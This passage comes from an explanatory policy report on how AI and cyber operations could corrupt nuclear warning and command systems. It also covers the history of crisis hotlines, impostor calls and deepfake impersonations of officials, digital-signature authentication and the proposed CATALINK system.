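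In this case, a hostile actor used a commercial AI model to study military communications. Such research comes well before a successful attack, and Schuler describes no break-in to a ship's systems. A naval communications terminal is also not the network that carries nuclear orders, although some military systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

AI also helps defenders, but *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, argues that it may help attackers more. The most capable models need a lot of computing power, so defenders may be unable to afford them for every part of their networks, while an attacker can concentrate on one weak spot. Future systems might also carry out entire attacks at a speed and scale that human teams cannot match.

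Attackers have repeatedly disrupted ordinary networks without such help. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recall that a 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid also cut the electricity company's customer phone lines, and that in 2003 a computer worm disabled safety displays at an Ohio nuclear power station for five hours. When they wrote in 2018, no such disruption of a nuclear weapons system was publicly known, and the Iranian case does not change that. This is weak evidence of safety, because neither the attacker nor the victim would want to disclose a successful attack. But there are also physical obstacles. Schneider points out that many links to command centres are encrypted and that an attacker would need physical access to them or a position close by. AI can speed up the search for software flaws, but it cannot give an attacker that access or proximity.

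In the near term, AI probably increases the danger most in the less protected systems around NC3, such as power supplies, contractors and the databases that feed intelligence reports. A breach there could alter what leaders believe, or make them suspect that an attack on the nuclear system itself had begun, even though it would not let anyone launch a missile.

### Is human control enough?

Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear use in November 2024. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve a decision before a system carries it out. A writer for the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy network that favours restraint, regards the US–Chinese emphasis on human control as a modest but significant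 entry point for wider arms control talks. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation among policy specialists, also presents the agreement as only a starting point.

The agreement does nothing about false information. NTI returned to that problem in November 2025. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 experts on nuclear security and technology, and presents the range of their answers rather than a consensus. It starts from the concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" if technology makes the information that person receives unreliable. Several interviewees feared "good decisions based on bad information".

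Interviewees described ways to corrupt the information a president receives, including hacked sensors, planted data and deepfakes of trusted people. Such a campaign could aim to provoke a mistaken nuclear retaliation, or to make the president doubt that a real attack was happening or that American forces were ready and loyal enough to respond. One interviewee worried that AI could instantly produce briefing papers so detailed and polished that a president would assume subordinates had already exercised their own judgement. A few months later, the ship report apparently had a similar effect on military staff.

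The number of alerts also affects how well a person can check them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy organisation, asks what Petrov would have done with dozens of simultaneous high-confidence alerts instead of one. It argues that a person who must approve a thousand AI targeting recommendations in a day is only rubber-stamping them.

In CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a study of rivalry among the three largest nuclear powers, Stokes, Kahl and colleagues argue that the risk from any particular use of AI depends on what role humans keep, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. These criteria are more useful than a general promise of human control. An AI tool that sorts satellite images alongside two other methods can fail without much harm, but the same tool is dangerous if every later report depends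 on it, even when a human approves each one.

CNAS recommends that the US government set policy and technical criteria for human involvement in every process related to nuclear weapons, which would extend to intelligence and warning. It also wants the government to build expertise that spans AI and nuclear weapons, include AI in reviews of the US arsenal, and invest in AI-enabled cyber and space defences. Abroad, it recommends norms for the safe use of AI in nuclear arsenals, talks that cover AI and nuclear risks together, close consultation with allies, and crisis-management arrangements with China and Russia. It acknowledges that poor relations with both countries will make those arrangements difficult.

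### Can AI improve warning?

Many of NTI's interviewees thought that AI could also make warning more reliable. Software that combines data from more sensors, faster than people can, might expose a false alarm earlier and give leaders more of their few minutes to think. In the ship case, a tool that automatically compared the report with the original manifest might have caught the error before any aircraft took off.

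Training such a system is difficult because no large-scale nuclear attack has ever happened. Developers would have to use synthetic data, meaning records of simulated attacks, and one interviewee stressed that they would need to validate it carefully. A system might learn the simulation's assumptions and fail when a real event looked different. According to AI Frontiers, making AI withstand deliberately manipulated inputs has historically been very hard.

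Shaw and colleagues propose a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct AI models would vote on a warning. As with human sources, the value of their agreement depends on whether their errors are independent. If each of three models raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases, and their errors were unrelated, two or more would do so together in only about 0.03 per cent of cases. If all three were trained on the same flawed data, a majority could still raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases. Models from different companies may share much of their training material, so a unanimous vote could mislead a leader more than a single answer would.

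The RAND researcher Edward Geist, whose work the NTI report discusses, expects that introducing false data into an adversary's systems will become easier than detecting it. If so, better AI alone will not restore confidence in warning data, and governments will need rules about what counts as confirmation.

### Tracing sources, confirming reports and restraining attacks

Source tracing means recording where each claim in a report came from and what people or software have done to it since. Schuler reports that the US military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. A basic standard could require every AI-assisted report to identify the passages that AI produced and link each claim to the original document. This would probably have exposed the ship error early, and it would help analysts notice when two reports share an origin. It is less effective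 against planted material, because even a complete and accurate record can trace a claim to a convincing forgery without revealing that the document is fake.

Independent confirmation covers part of that gap. Dual phenomenology already uses it for missile warning. For intelligence, the equivalent would be evidence that the same deceiver could not easily have supplied. For example, inspectors could check a ship's cargo to test a claim based on its documents. Confirmation takes time, so it is more practical when a ship is days from port than when a missile is minutes from impact.

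Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recommend giving leaders more time to decide, which they say may be the only way to compensate for the cyber threat to warning systems. Their study group debated letting a president order retaliation with a delay of perhaps ten hours, then cancel it if the warning proved false. Supporters thought this would preserve deterrence while allowing for error. Critics feared that a delayed order would be easier to give, that cancelling it might fail, and that a leak could provoke the attack everyone feared.

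Governments could also pledge not to launch cyberattacks on each other's NC3. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider such an agreement hard to reach and essentially impossible to verify, because many systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. It would probably also be hard to keep, since most teams with access in the wargame used it once the crisis worsened. A pledge could still help leaders interpret an intrusion. If Washington and Moscow had both made one, each would have more reason to suspect a third party before blaming the other.

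For the same reason, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer propose that the United States start by talking with Russia about cyber threats to nuclear weapons, including interference by third parties. The two governments could develop norms against such attacks, and their militaries could cooperate on early warning to reduce the chance that a false alarm deceives either side. Each side would need to trust only that the other doesn't want to be tricked into a nuclear war.

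As an alternative to a pledge, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer suggest that countries separate their nuclear systems from their conventional ones, so that nobody attacks the nuclear system by accident. According to Schneider's analysis, however, an attacker who knows exactly which network is nuclear can also target it with more confidence, so separation may reduce inadvertent escalation but make a deliberate first strike more tempting. Spreading each network over many smaller centres with several routes between them would counter this, because an attacker could not be sure of disabling enough of it. That protection does not depend on an adversary's promise, but Schneider describes a separate and widely dispersed network as the least efficient and most expensive design.

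## Hotlines, impersonation and the authentication of messages

A leader who trusts neither a video nor an intelligence report can still ask the adversary what is happening. This was hard during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to each other through ordinary diplomatic channels and some messages took many hours to arrive. At one of the tensest points, Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended.

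According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), the United States proposed a direct link in December 1962, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and a teletype line between Washington and Moscow opened that August. The line has always carried text, although films show a red telephone. Satellites supplemented the cables from 1978, fax machines replaced the teletype by 1986, and since 2008 the two governments have used a dedicated email system. Writing is slower than talking, but it gives translators exact words to work from and doesn't require anyone to recognise a voice.

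The hotline can also make a crisis worse. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. As Israel advanced in Syria, Premier Alexei Kosygin used the line to warn President Lyndon Johnson of a clash that could lead to a "grave catastrophe". Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. In 1971 Henry Kissinger helped draft a hotline message that he later said was meant to keep up the pressure on Moscow.

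### Which nuclear-armed states have hotlines

Walker and Facini's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2022) maps the publicly known links between nuclear-armed states as of July 2022. The table combines their findings with Miller's.

| Pair | Leaders | Militaries and other officials |
|---|---|---|
| United States–Russia | Text link since 1963, now secure email | Cyber and space lines; military line for the war in Ukraine; nuclear risk reduction centres |
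| France–Russia, Britain–Russia | Direct links dating from 1966 and 1967 | None listed |
| United States–China | Line from the late 1990s, apparently unused | Defence telephone link since 2008, rarely used; military audio and video links; cyber and space lines |
| Russia–China | Telephone line from the 1990s | Defence ministries, since 2008 |
| India–Pakistan | Prime ministers' line, status unclear | Heads of military operations, since 1971; foreign ministries' line for nuclear incidents, probably obsolete |
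| India–China | Agreement in 2010, which disputes over details delayed | Several lines between army commanders |
| United States–India | Line since 2015 | National security advisers |

The atlas shows no line between North Korea and any other nuclear-armed state, and Pakistan's only lines go to India. In 2018 President Trump said he had given Kim Jong Un a direct telephone number. Miller describes this arrangement as a kind of private hotline with none of the usual protections.

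A modest hotline can matter more than a prestigious one. The link between the Indian and Pakistani militaries was noisy and unreliable for decades, but on 10 May 2025 India's foreign secretary announced that the two countries' heads of military operations had spoken by telephone and agreed to stop firing.

### What a crisis message needs

A crisis message has to arrive and be authentic, the recipient has to believe what it says, and someone with the authority to answer has to do so. Failing any one of these conditions can make the message useless.

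*To the Point of Failure* (Walker and Wehsener, 2022) describes several such failures. In 1961, the year of the Berlin crisis, the link between NORAD and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and missiles, failed by accident. The command also lost contact with three missile-warning sites and wondered whether an attack had begun. The link was within one country's forces, but a silent hotline could raise the same fear.

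On 11 September 2001 President Putin, worried by the higher alert level of American nuclear forces, called President George W. Bush. The call arrived, but the White House could not reach Bush aboard Air Force One, so nobody with the necessary authority answered it. In June 1967 Johnson's message to Kosygin was authentic and prompt, but Kosygin did not believe it. Johnson had passed on assurances that Israel had stopped military action in Syria, and Kosygin replied that events did not bear them out. The message made Johnson look either uninformed or dishonest.

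### Impostors

The most serious known authentication failure occurred on 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai. A man pretending to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. Dawn reported that Zardari's staff had bypassed the standard procedures because of the tension. Pakistan's air force spent the next 24 hours on its highest alert, according to Reuters. The caller also tried to reach the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, but American officials made their own checks and did not put him through.

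The hoax came to light because alarmed Pakistani officials asked Western governments to restrain India. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* describes how Rice telephoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had made the call. Mukherjee had not made it, but Pakistan's information minister insisted that it had come from "a verified official phone number" at India's foreign ministry, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) reported.

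A year later, investigators gave a different account in Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war*, identifying the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who had phoned from a jail in Hyderabad, Pakistan, and had also called the army chief. If both accounts are right, the displayed number was false, and checking it only made the staff more confident in an impostor.

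In July 2020 Poland's President Andrzej Duda spent ten minutes talking rather candidly to a man he believed was the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. The callers were Vovan and Lexus, a Russian comedy duo who deny long-standing allegations of ties to Russian intelligence. They revealed the hoax by publishing the recording. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) cites the call as a deepfake that deceived a world leader, but offers no evidence that the callers used AI. The institute's earlier *Playing Telephone* (Walker, 2022) lists the call among about 20 hoaxes that reached senior politicians, attributes the lapses broadly to poor procedure, and treats convincing deepfakes as a future threat. The Duda call is therefore better evidence of weak screening than of deepfakes.

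AI played a much clearer part in an impersonation in September 2024. Senator Ben Cardin, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, accepted an emailed invitation to a Zoom call with Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller looked and sounded like Kuleba, but Cardin became suspicious when he was pressed on politically loaded subjects, including whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin ended the call, and the State Department confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba, according to a warning that Senate security staff sent to other offices.

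In June 2025 an unknown person began using AI to imitate the voice and writing style of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. According to a State Department cable, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal, and left voice messages for at least two people. US officials called the attempts unsophisticated and unsuccessful. The department said little publicly about how it had discovered them.

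All these impostors used ordinary telephones, email, Zoom or Signal, so the cases are not evidence about the security of dedicated hotlines. They do show that officials can be deceived when they use ordinary channels for convenience. Walker expects better imitation to keep leaders on the line for longer, giving a deceiver more time to persuade them. Yet the 2008 call, which used no synthetic voice, had by far the gravest military effect because it came in the middle of a crisis. The simplest defence, whether or not the voice is synthetic, is to hang up and ring the supposed caller back on a number already on file. Rice's call to Mukherjee served much the same purpose, but came only after Pakistan had put its air force on alert.

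### Russia's "dirty bomb" claim, October 2022

On 23 October 2022, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts to allege that Ukraine was preparing to use a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Nobody doubted that the caller was Shoigu, so proof of identity would not have helped Western governments assess the allegation. The United States, Britain and France called it "transparently false" and warned Russia not to use it as a pretext for escalation.

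*Six Days in October*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reconstructs what happened next. On 24 October the chief of the Russian general staff repeated the claim in calls to his American and British counterparts, and a Russian general announced that troops were preparing to operate in a radioactive environment. On 26 October Putin oversaw an annual exercise that simulated a massive nuclear strike, while Shoigu called the defence ministers of India and China. The next day Putin said that Russia had no political or military reason to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The warnings stopped abruptly after 28 October.

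The nuclear policy scholar Polina Sinovets argues that the campaign risked a war between NATO and Russia. According to Drollette's summary of her argument, Putin wanted to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance and to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro River. The summary also mentions deepfakes, but the CSIS chronology lists only genuine calls, speeches, briefings and a letter to the United Nations.

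CSIS is less certain about the motive and sets out five explanations: preparation for nuclear use, a veiled threat, sincere belief, an appeal to the Russian public, and distraction from other activity. It finds that preparation and sincere belief fit much of the evidence. A veiled threat fits less well, because Moscow made no clear demand and US officials saw no unusual movement of Russian nuclear forces. Biden said at the time that he did not know the claim's purpose.

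Shoigu would have sounded the same whether he was lying or repeating bad intelligence that he believed. Authentication proves who is speaking, not whether the speaker is honest or correct. The American response allowed for both possibilities. It consisted almost entirely of statements and private diplomacy, including requests to India and China to oppose nuclear use, and avoided bomber patrols or alerts that a frightened Russian leadership might have taken as preparations for an attack.

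### The Geneva exercise, February 2026

On 18 February 2026, IST brought diplomats, policy experts and technologists together in Geneva to play through a crisis among four fictional nuclear-armed states. Damage to undersea cables first cut internet and secure military communications. Further technical failures followed over several turns, and players received unreliable and incomplete information.

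Players increasingly struggled to distinguish deliberate deception from technical failure, which even historians of past false alarms find difficult. The distinction affected whether they thought their state should respond with diplomacy or force. Some tried to reach the other side through social media and public speeches, but these channels raised new doubts. Intermediaries and diplomats could vouch for a message, but this caused delays when the players had little time.

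IST calls these findings preliminary. Communications failed from the start of the exercise, so it could not show how much a working hotline would have helped. IST also promotes its own communications system, so it has an interest in concluding that existing lines are inadequate. Still, the players' confusion is plausible, because a government that loses a cable cannot tell from the loss alone who cut it and would usually find out by asking.

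### Matching remedies to failures

Steins (2025), in *Securing the Signal*, another IST study, pairs four scenarios with remedies.

| Scenario | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Governments share no rules for using a line | US–Russian military line in Syria | Voluntary rules and regular practice |
| A government uses a line for threats or delay | China's conditions for better communication | Shared rules, including a duty to respond at any hour |
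| An impostor uses AI | Fake video of the mayor of Kyiv | Biometric checks, such as fingerprints or iris scans |
| An electromagnetic pulse or cyberattack disables the line | Sabotage of infrastructure in a crisis | A hardened network with many routes |

The Syrian example shows how a working line can fail to prevent a clash. Russia began to use the line for ambiguous threats, so each side came to doubt the other's messages. Russia then warned American forces to leave a position ahead of an attack. The Americans replied that they were staying, but Russia misread their intent and went ahead with the attack. The fighting left dozens of Russian casualties.

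The Kyiv example is weaker. In June 2022 several European mayors held video calls with someone posing as Vitali Klitschko, and early reports blamed a deepfake. Journalists at the German broadcaster ARD later traced the footage to a real interview, which the callers had apparently cut up and replayed. As with the Duda call, people were quick to attribute an older kind of trick to AI.

Steins acknowledges that every remedy has a drawback. Rivals are slow to agree on rules, notifications can expose military activity, and a rival might see a hardened network as preparation for war. Steins rates voiceprints as only moderately secure and highly open to misuse, and rates iris scans better on both counts. Voiceprints also rely on the voice, which AI has become good at imitating.

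*Lost Signals* (Murphy, 2026), IST's latest study of the subject, likewise combines political and technical recommendations. It examines whether leaders can still trust the hotlines set up after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis in an emergency.

### How a digital signature works

Participants in Geneva wanted cryptographic proof of authenticity at every stage of a message's journey. The standard tool is a digital signature, which works in four steps:

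1. Before any crisis, each government creates a pair of linked keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret inside a protected device and gives the public key to the other governments, ideally in person.
2. When a leader sends a message, the device calculates a fingerprint of the text, a number of fixed length. Changing even one character produces a different fingerprint.
3. The device combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature, and sends it with the message.
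4. The recipient's device calculates the fingerprint of the text that arrived and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If they do not match, someone has altered the message or signed it with a different key.

RSA, a widely used signature method, can be shown with small numbers. Suppose that the public key consists of 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the message's fingerprint is 4. The sender raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

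4⁷ = 16,384 = (496 × 33) + 16, so the signature is 16.

The recipient raises the signature to the public power of 3 and does the same:

16³ = 4,096 = (124 × 33) + 4, which returns the fingerprint, 4.

If an intruder had changed the text so that its fingerprint became 5, the check would still return 4, and the mismatch would expose the change. With this toy key, anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11, calculate the private key from those factors and forge signatures. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no publicly known method can factor in a useful time on existing computers.

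A valid signature shows that a particular private key signed a particular text, but not that the text is true or what the sender intends. Shoigu's claim would have passed verification if he had sent it as a signed text. A valid signature also does not prove that the leader signed the message, because an intruder who controls the leader's device, or an aide who has stolen it, can produce valid signatures. An adversary could also record a genuine message and resend it later, so the signed text needs a date and a serial number.

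Digital signatures would have exposed the 2008 caller only if Zardari's staff had refused to act on an unsigned message. That night, they set aside the checks they already had. A government would have to decide in advance that urgency never justifies an exception, and practise the procedure often enough that staff do not look for a quicker alternative.

### CATALINK

IST's proposed backstop is CATALINK, a message system that would link the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. It has three parts. The Puck is a simple, secure messaging device for a leader. The Broker connects the Puck to the transmission network. The Resilient Omnifrequency Crisis Communications System (ROCCS) is a permanently active global mesh network that can reroute messages if some connections fail.

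The idea came from a workshop involving the Stanley Center, the Nautilus Institute and IST, whose results appeared in May 2020. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance*, the system would be voluntary, supplement existing hotlines, and provide links where none exist. The new links would matter most for North Korea and Pakistan.

CATALINK remains a design. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) calls it a "blueprint" on its *CATALINK* page and in its account of the Geneva exercise in March 2026. The Swiss and German foreign ministries support the project, but neither country has nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed governments would have to trust equipment they share with their adversaries, and Walker and Wehsener list the fear of foreign hardware and software among the reasons states avoid crisis channels. They also say that many states would rather lose a sensitive message than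 have an adversary intercept it.

### Governments that do not answer

CATALINK is mainly meant to ensure that messages arrive and are authentic. Critics of hotlines can reply that delivery and authenticity are rarely the decisive problems. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the country, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers. The Chinese and American leaders also seem to have left their hotline unused in 1999, when NATO aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Founders Pledge's *Call me, maybe*, a review for charitable donors, finds the case for hotlines clear in theory but their effectiveness highly uncertain.

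IST accepts much of this. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official who spoke at the Geneva workshop, stressed that hotlines depend on trust, aligned incentives and authority that leaders have delegated beforehand. Walker and Wehsener recommend that governments settle in advance which incidents warrant a message, who decides to send it, who writes it and who may act for an absent leader. Regular rehearsals with the other side would make a call less of a political event. The US and Russian risk reduction centres already exchange messages daily.

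This works well when an officer doesn't answer a telephone because nobody has given permission, but poorly when not answering is the policy. In a 2023 working paper, China supported better crisis communication only on the condition that broader security conditions improve first. Steins regards such preconditions as a way to stall. Walker and Wehsener report a less cynical explanation from the scholar Tong Zhao, that Beijing fears adversaries would use the channels to spread disinformation. Authentication would only partly ease that fear, since an authenticated American official could still lie.

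An advantage of a text system over a telephone is that leaders who refuse to respond can still read the message. A sentence such as "the launch you have detected is a test" could therefore be useful without a reply, although the sender would not know whether it had changed anything.

On 16 July 2026, Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and former political leaders signed the Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI (CADE, *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI*, 2026). The signatories included two winners of the Nobel Peace Prize, former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the Congolese doctor Denis Mukwege (The Elders, *Humanity at the Threshold*, 2026). They signed at the end of a three-day assembly with more than 200 participants, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI,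 Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026).

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) urges nuclear-armed states to "strengthen crisis communications", extend decision time and prevent cyber operations against nuclear command, control and communications. It does not specify which lines to build or how to authenticate messages. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) is more practical. It proposes that governments test their hotlines regularly, create the missing ones, and add AI incidents and cyber disruption to their crisis procedures. Two governments could agree on much of this without waiting for a treaty.
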